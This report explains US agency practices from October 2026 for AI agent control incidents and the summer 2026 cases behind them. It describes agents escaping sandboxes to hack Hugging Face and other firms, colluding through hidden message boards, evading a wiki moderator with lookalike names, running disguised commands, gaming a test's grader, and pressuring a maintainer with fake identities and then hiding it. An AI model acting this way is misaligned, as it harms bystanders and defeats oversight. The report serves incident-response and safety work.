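# The NSA and CISA in the October 2026 Practices for AI Agent Incidents

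## What did NIST, the NSA and CISA publish in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026, three US government bodies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test AI agents, which are AI systems that can act on their own to pursue a given goal. The practices deal with incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, such as breaking out of a test environment and into another company's computers. The three bodies are the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST CAISSI), the Super Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA SISC), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI,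 is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not just AI that surpasses humans.

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops technical standards and guidelines. The NSA is an intelligence agency that gathers foreign signals and works on cybersecurity. CISA is the civilian cyber defense agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The first page of the October practices lists all three as authors but doesn't show who wrote what. Press accounts ranked the agencies differently. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, put CISA and the NSA in the lead. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, credited NIST and CISA and treated the NSA center as their collaborator. In its own press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) said it had joined NIST, CISA "and others",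 without naming the others.

The NSA calls the document a Cybersecurity Information Sheet, the same label it might give to advice on a software flaw. The document is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may share it. The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security organizations use to show how widely recipients may share information. This is version 1.0, and the authors expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organizations carry out the practices. They left incident severity scores, among other things, for future work. Even so, Johnson described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI models.

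### Agents, operators and sandboxes

An AI agent carries out steps itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question with text and a person decides what to do with the answer. In the agencies' definition, an agent usually consists of at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. If an organization sets an agent to find a security flaw in a program, for example, the model produces a command, the scaffolding runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next command. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or someone stops it. A long task may take many cycles, with no person checking each one. Some systems contain several sub-agents and additional software that coordinates them.

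The operator is the organization that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. While a model is in development, the operator is often the company building it. The operator can set limits through written instructions, technical barriers such as a blocked network connection, or expectations so obvious that nobody wrote them down. The agencies count implicit limits as well as explicit ones.

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Some are deliberately risky. To learn whether a model could help a hacker, for example, testers may give it hacking tools and a practice target. They may also loosen the safeguards that normally make it refuse, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. Hale notes that the guidance is especially relevant to models before deployment and to models with reduced safeguards.

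Testers therefore run such agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. If the testers overlook a working internet connection on one machine in the sandbox, an agent searching for routes to its goal may find and use it. Johnson points out that the model is only one source of risk. The software around it, the computer that hosts it and the wider network also need examining, and each can hold a safeguard that stops the agent or reveals what it is doing.

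Incident response is the organized work of dealing with failures and break-ins in computer systems. It includes preparing for incidents, detecting them, limiting the damage, and restoring normal service. It starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", as Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, puts it. An organization that accepts this premise still tries to prevent incidents, but also invests in detecting them early and keeping the damage small. NIST maintains the standard American guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and the October practices explicitly build on its third revision.

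### Why the title says "super intelligence"

The name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The October practices, published 17 days later, are an early example of the new vocabulary in a technical document.

Trump had tried out the name about a week earlier in a speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and this poll is the only consultation the order cites. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence".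 Stanciuc reports that the reason for the change was that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord.

The change is in terminology. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that federal agencies must use “Super Intelligence” (SI) in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term “artificial intelligence”. For the purposes of the order, SI includes whatever meets the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations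 or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition covers spam filters as well as the most advanced agents. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

Wiley Rein warns that federal language could cause problems if it diverges from the term "AI" used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. In the October practices, an "SI agent" is an AI agent of a kind that companies already train and sell. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, so a reader who knows that usage could mistake the document for a plan against such a system.

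### The five stages and the ten practices

The document's central term is "SI control incident", or control incident for short. One happens when an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits on its task or on human oversight. The NSA's press release gives three examples of what can follow: an agent gets around restrictions to reach off-limits systems or tools, moves sensitive data where it should not go, or exploits a software vulnerability to gain access. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

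The agencies grouped their ten practices into five stages of handling such incidents.

| Stage | Practice | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Restrict what the agent can reach and build the means to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness | Agree on criteria, train staff and rehearse |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch for actions outside the task |
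| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Check that the monitoring works and protect it |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Keep and study the records of what the agent did |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Limit the harm and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Test and repair the barriers before a restart |
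| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Work with outsiders whom the incident touched |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Inform the authorities |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Let others learn about the incident |

The practices are listed in the order an incident unfolds, but the agencies want organizations to consult and apply them continuously. For instance, a company that has just shut down an agent under practice 6 may discover a gap in its technical controls under practice 1.

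Practice 1 contains much of the engineering advice. An operator should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Where possible, the operator should run the agent on single-use infrastructure so that nothing carries over to the next run. The operator should also limit network access to approved destinations, route the traffic through a monitored gateway, and tell the agent clearly what the task includes and what is out of bounds.

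Under the practice, operators should also look for "persistence mechanisms", places where an agent could store something that outlasts its session. Johnson explains the worry as agents leaving notes for one another and working together in secret. The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model where nobody monitors it. They also advise operators to plan their defenses expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An operator who follows that advice will not assume that an agent will miss a weak spot just because its task is unrelated to security.

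Practice 2 covers people and procedures. Under it, organizations should decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity, and they should run drills. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which matters because the owner of a breached system may notice the breach before the agent's operator does. Finally, they should work with independent external auditors and evaluators. The choice of these outside groups is currently disputed. Johnson reports that critics have argued that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits and private research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms.

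Another open question is how far operators should trust AI to supervise AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the October practices as a warning against relying on such systems alone. The passage he quotes covers only red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find weaknesses in the controls. The agencies recommend that both humans and AI systems do this, and that AI systems do it only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

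Johnson also reports that the agencies want companies to adopt shutdown policies that set out when to take a model or a test offline. They want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the risks. An engineer running a test may be able to stop it within seconds, but deciding whether to resume an expensive project after an incident involves money and deadlines as well as security.

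### Whom the practices address

The agencies wrote primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long, many-step ("long-horizon") tasks with limited human supervision. In practice, these are the leading AI companies and the firms that test models for them. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, organizations that use such agents in their own business.

Four days later, the NSA addressed a much wider audience. Its press release strongly encouraged all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, and called them particularly crucial for network defenders and for people who protect national security systems in the Department of War and among its suppliers. The two descriptions of the audience do not fit together well. A parts manufacturer that uses an agent to sort invoices has no model weights to guard and no sandbox for testing hacking skills, although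 it could well use the advice on limiting access and rehearsing a shutdown. The practices are voluntary for both audiences, and are described that way in their opening sentence.

### Incidents without an attacker

The guidance came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. That helps to explain why the government wanted to publish guidance, but not its choice of authors. NIST is the obvious one because it already writes the standard guide to incident response, and in May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, the workshop covered attacks that target AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Attacks on AI systems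 and misuse of them are plainly matters for security agencies, but the October practices are about the agent's own uninstructed actions.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin that CISA issued on 1 December, is closer to the agency's usual work. It describes intruders who use AI agents to automate parts of their attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the agents made the attacks faster and more numerous but did not change the methods or the weaknesses that the intruders exploit. It therefore gave familiar advice, which was to take systems off the open internet, install security updates promptly and use logins that resist phishing. These cases also involve agents, but a hostile person directs them, and the defender's job is to keep that person out.

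The NSA and CISA are known for defending against attackers, but the document they signed with NIST is about control incidents, which have no attacker behind them. The agencies' definition excludes cases where an outsider has tricked an agent into an action, because they count that action as instructed. In a control incident, the agent belongs to the organization that has to respond, runs on that organization's computers, and may have received its access from the same staff who must now cut it off.

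## What had AI agents done in the months before?

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents from four American developers got into outsiders' computers and websites during testing or training. The cases became public between 16 July and 24 September, the last about three weeks before the October practices.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach.

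In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task in the test requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models got out of an environment meant to be closed, reached the internet and looked for answers at Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other online services.

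OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), dates the first signs to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and this grew into a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviors in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't grasp their significance. They had the service repaired, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Within days they were running commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data and a range of credentials.

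Unusual activity inside OpenAI's network triggered the company's own alarm on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and only because they had contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes a list that one of the three, Ajeya Cotra, later made of what had surprised her. Some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. In less than a week they left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another. Earlier accounts had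 assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

The August reports also showed that the agents' motives were more complicated than they had seemed. Most agents already had a trick for working out the hidden answers, but OpenAI found that many continued the attack because public material about the test led them to reason that the grading software would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The difficulty of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

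### One testing firm, three developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

All three involved a test environment supplied by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills for AI developers. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent attacks a fictional company to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

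In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and one of them belonged to a security company whose credentials the agent then used. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

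The models differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The research model stopped. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

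Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. It managed to reach two, and neither had noticed anything.

The press first reported Meta's case in early August. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites people who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes Meta's statement but does not identify the victim.

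Google was the last developer to confirm a case. On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular was running. The test again involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular told Sabin that the same problems had caused the other developers' cases, that it had since fixed those problems, and that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google therefore went about seven weeks without publicly disclosing the break-ins. It had judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times'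 *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), although its security team did contact the affected companies.

The cases at three developers came from one firm's test setup, so a simple count of break-ins makes the problem look more widespread than the evidence supports. The cases show what several different models do when an environment meant to be closed is actually open, but not how often that happens.

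### The UK government's own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

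In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

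AISI says that no agent escaped from a sandbox. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had never seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but that can't fully explain the agents' behavior, since they behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

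The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no real-world harm, though AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

Two further cases involved OpenAI's agents. One took place on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives a timeline on his blog. Agents began posting there on 24 May, and on 2 June a human moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from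 a final burst at the start of July.

The agents were using the wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Some of them posted under a name almost identical to the administrator's, with one letter swapped for its Cyrillic lookalike. Outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. They took it to Reuters, which published the story in early September. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites Reuters's sources as saying that OpenAI had known for weeks. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean it had known for about ten weeks. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and that the matter did not belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns on AI regulation,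 asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress.

In the other case, in June, OpenAI asked an unreleased model during an internal evaluation to find out how much the government spent on certain medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model couldn't get the figures straight away from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a government website. It tried one approach after another until it gained non-public access, then ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. The public learned of the incident from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 24 September, and OpenAI published its own account the following Monday (Uren, 2026, *“Rogue” AI Isn't Going Anywhere*). Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government had heard nothing until September. Albanese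 called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Medicare case matters beyond its politics because the agent's task was to look up some statistics. Most of the other agents had instructions to hack something and hacked the wrong thing. A developer could hope to solve that problem by running hacking tests more carefully, but this would not have helped in the Medicare case.

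### Late discovery and later disclosure

In all of these cases the agent belonged to or was working for the organization that had set its task, and no outsider had taken it over. Sometimes two organizations ran the agent together, as Anthropic and Irregular did, and AISI was testing models that other organizations had built. The people affected had no part in the tests. They included Hugging Face's security staff, a company whose customer-facing systems were open to a stranger, and a volunteer who was deleting pages from a wiki. They were also poorly placed to understand what was happening. Hugging Face caught the intruder but could not identify it, and the DseWiki moderator took the agents for spammers.

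| Agents and outside party | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents; Hugging Face | July, with first signs in May | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's Claude; three organizations | From April | Anthropic reviewed old test records | 30 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark; an unnamed company | By early August | Press report, then Meta's statement | Early August |
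| Claude and GPT agents in AISI's test; open-source maintainers and others | 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring | By 9 September |
| OpenAI's agents; DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Outside researchers searched the web | Early September |
| Google's Gemini; three companies | May | Irregular notified developers in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI's model; Medicare statistics portal | June | Australia's prime minister announced it | 24 September |

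AISI noticed within days, but elsewhere the delays ran to weeks or months, for different reasons. Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents but published its findings within a week of starting its review. Google was slow to disclose what it knew. At OpenAI, information that one team had in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. Using early press reports, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler estimated a gap of about a week between the agents' escape and OpenAI's recognition of them. Counted from the late-May observations in OpenAI's later timeline, the gap was closer to eight weeks. Most of these companies had to work out for themselves whom the law required them to notify, and how soon.

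### How many cases went unnoticed?

When the October practices appeared, some people suspected that the known cases were a small share of the total. Johnson writes that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. He does not name these researchers or explain how the figure was estimated. It is also unclear what counts as a single escape, since the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one or as 700.

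Some evidence points to an undercount. Soon after the wiki story broke, volunteers found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Uren cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had found dozens of examples of undesirable behavior in its own review. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

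Only two organizations published the total they examined along with the number of incidents, and their rates differ widely. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. They were counting different things under different conditions, and AISI had deliberately left internet access open. The rates are too far apart to estimate an industry total from them. The evidence supports a total in the dozens, and any figure in the thousands is a guess that the companies' records could confirm or refute.

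### Were the agents "rogue"?

Much of the press called these agents "rogue". Moody considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. In a Fortune column, *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) likewise asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. A rogue employee has motives and turns against an employer, whereas Anthropic saw no sign in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something other than what people intend. On this view, whoever left the internet connection open deserves more attention than the model that used it.

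That account fits the Irregular cases better than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead gathered access and credentials for the group. Cotra describes agents that risked failing their tasks to help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts her team studied, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. OpenAI attributes the incident partly to misalignment. Moody, who quotes Cotra at length, admits it's hard to describe such conduct without human-sounding words.

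The critics of the word do not deny that the break-ins happened or were serious. Several security specialists interviewed or quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) object instead to predicting catastrophe from these incidents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne says the hacks deserve to be taken seriously but complains that people are using them as an excuse for doom-laden arguments. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, points to controls that companies could already apply, such as monitoring agents and restricting their permissions. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves and run in the wild, because the machines they need exist almost only in data centers.

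Tait's argument covers only one of the feared scenarios. Cotra worries that agents could sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, on the same machines Tait has in mind. She thinks they will probably be able to do so within six months. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, though that falls far short of staying there undetected.

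A response team can begin work without settling the dispute over what, if anything, the agent wanted. The agencies' term, "control incident", depends on what an agent did and whether anyone had instructed it to.

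## What can the NSA center, CISA and the NIST center each do?

The NSA center draws on secret intelligence about foreign hackers, CISA helps organizations deal with break-ins, and the NIST center tests AI models by agreement with the companies that build them. None of these three bodies, which wrote the October practices, can order an AI developer to shut down an agent or repair a sandbox.

### The NSA center

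General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, as US defense and intelligence systems were adopting more AI, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center brought together several NSA groups that were already working on AI security. Its jobs included "leveraging foreign intelligence insights," in Nakasone's words, and helping to write guidelines and risk frameworks, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*.

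The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private companies and international partners to protect the defense industry, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 later gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish the AI security center. It had already been running for more than a year, so the act's main effect was to turn one director's decision into a legal duty. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the act requires the center to write guidance on countering "counter-artificial intelligence techniques", meaning ways to manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and to promote secure use of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems.

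National security systems are the government computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The NSA's director is the National Manager for these systems. Blaze News' *NSA to launch AI security center to oversee development and integration* reports that an NSA spokesperson cited this role in 2023 as one reason to put the center at the NSA. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 lets the National Manager issue binding directives to the federal agencies that own such systems. The NSA offers defense contractors help instead of issuing them directives. The leading AI developers are partly in this group, because in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

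After the executive order of September 2026, the center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its mission still covers only national security systems and the defense industry, according to its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The NSA defines security more broadly there, as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An agent that breaks into a stranger's database is doing the wrong thing, but the rest of the definition is about digital attacks, thefts and damage. General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, also named two aims in 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force: protecting AI companies' intellectual property, and defending models so that people use them properly.

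The NSA can add knowledge of foreign adversaries to a company's own security work. It may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a developer's model weights before the developer notices. It can then warn the company or publish advice that doesn't reveal the source. In May 2025, the NSA center led joint guidance on securing the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems. In December 2025, the NSA joined CISA and Australia's cyber agency in advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The NSA lists both publications in its AI news.

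The NSA has less control over what it knows about American AI models, because it depends on the developers for access. Axios reported in April 2026 that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, even though the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). By late June the agency's red teams had reportedly lost their access. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), they had been using the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access.

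Two months later, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA had a key role in the government's new voluntary program for testing them, but the deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In a statement on 8 December, the agency described its current work with AI companies as a joint defense against foreign intelligence services, which it said were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, reports the statement but does not say which companies take part or what the NSA does for them.

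### CISA

Congress created CISA in 2018. The agency protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and water utilities. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, so CISA spends a good deal of its time giving advice that the owners don't have to follow.

CISA has more authority over civilian federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on the security of their systems, and CISA does this work for the department. In 2017, a year before CISA took its present form, the department used a directive to make agencies remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. CISA could use the same power to make agencies disconnect an AI product it considered dangerous. The developer would lose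 government users but could keep running the agent in its own sandbox.

By law, CISA provides incident response to organizations outside the federal government "upon request". Its specialists can look for an intruder and help get systems running again. If an agent broke into a hospital, the hospital could ask for this help whether a criminal was using the agent or it was a developer's test model. CISA could also warn other possible victims through its alerts and bulletins, such as the 1 December bulletin on intruders who use AI agents. These reach many organizations that have never heard of the developer. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reads the December bulletin mainly as advice to contain such intrusions sooner.

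CISA also has staff who test systems by breaking into them. In August 2026 it published the results of simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organizations. One security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The testers then continued against the stronger team as if they had already got in, to learn what a more successful attacker could do. They gained control of the central network accounts at both organizations. Outsiders testing a developer's sandbox would need much the same skills, although an agent would start inside the network and try to get out, rather than trying to break in as a hacker does.

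Much of what CISA knows about new attacks comes from victims' reports, most of them voluntary. In November it expanded its reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods, using the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques. A rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and in July CISA still expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

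The October practices list CISA as a whole agency, whereas the NSA and NIST signed through specialist AI centers. CISA has no comparable center. Some of its AI work has gone through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with companies and other governments, which published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI-related security incidents. Under this arrangement, the people who deal with ordinary break-ins will also see the ones that involve AI, which is an advantage. But CISA depends more than the NSA and NIST on outsiders to explain how an agent works.

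CISA is also short of staff. It lost about a third of its employees in the first year of the second Trump administration, through cuts and departures, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The agency had roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025, so filling all 600 jobs would replace only a little more than half of those who left. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency in late October as still recovering from the cuts.

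Staff numbers matter more for CISA than for the NSA and NIST centers because only CISA would send people to a victim. Hugging Face had dozens of servers to check after it was attacked, and a few incidents of that size at once could occupy many responders. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported that CISA gave its staff internal guidance in November on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

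### The NIST center

The NIST center has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, shortly after an executive order on safe AI. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center also began to focus more on national security and competition with China. The order of September 2026 changed "AI" in the name to "Super Intelligence", making it CAISSI.

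The testing continued after these changes. By June 2026 the center had also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives.

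NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for hidden malicious behavior, and recently assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its duties also include resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for American technology.

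The list does not include incident response. The center has no team that a company could call in to trace an intruder or clean a server, and nothing suggests that it runs a watch desk. It does have experience with how models behave under test, which the other agencies largely lack. Its research blog includes a piece on agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to what OpenAI's agents were doing when they looked for hidden answers at Hugging Face. If a developer whose model the center had tested reported a break-in, the staff might be able to tell responders whether the model had tried anything similar before.

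Most of the NIST center's influence comes through written guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft method for measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives its users. NIST as a whole also addresses incidents through guidance. After its May workshop on the subject, it listed future work that includes updating its incident response guide and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. That guidance could shape how a company handles future incidents but would do little during one already under way.

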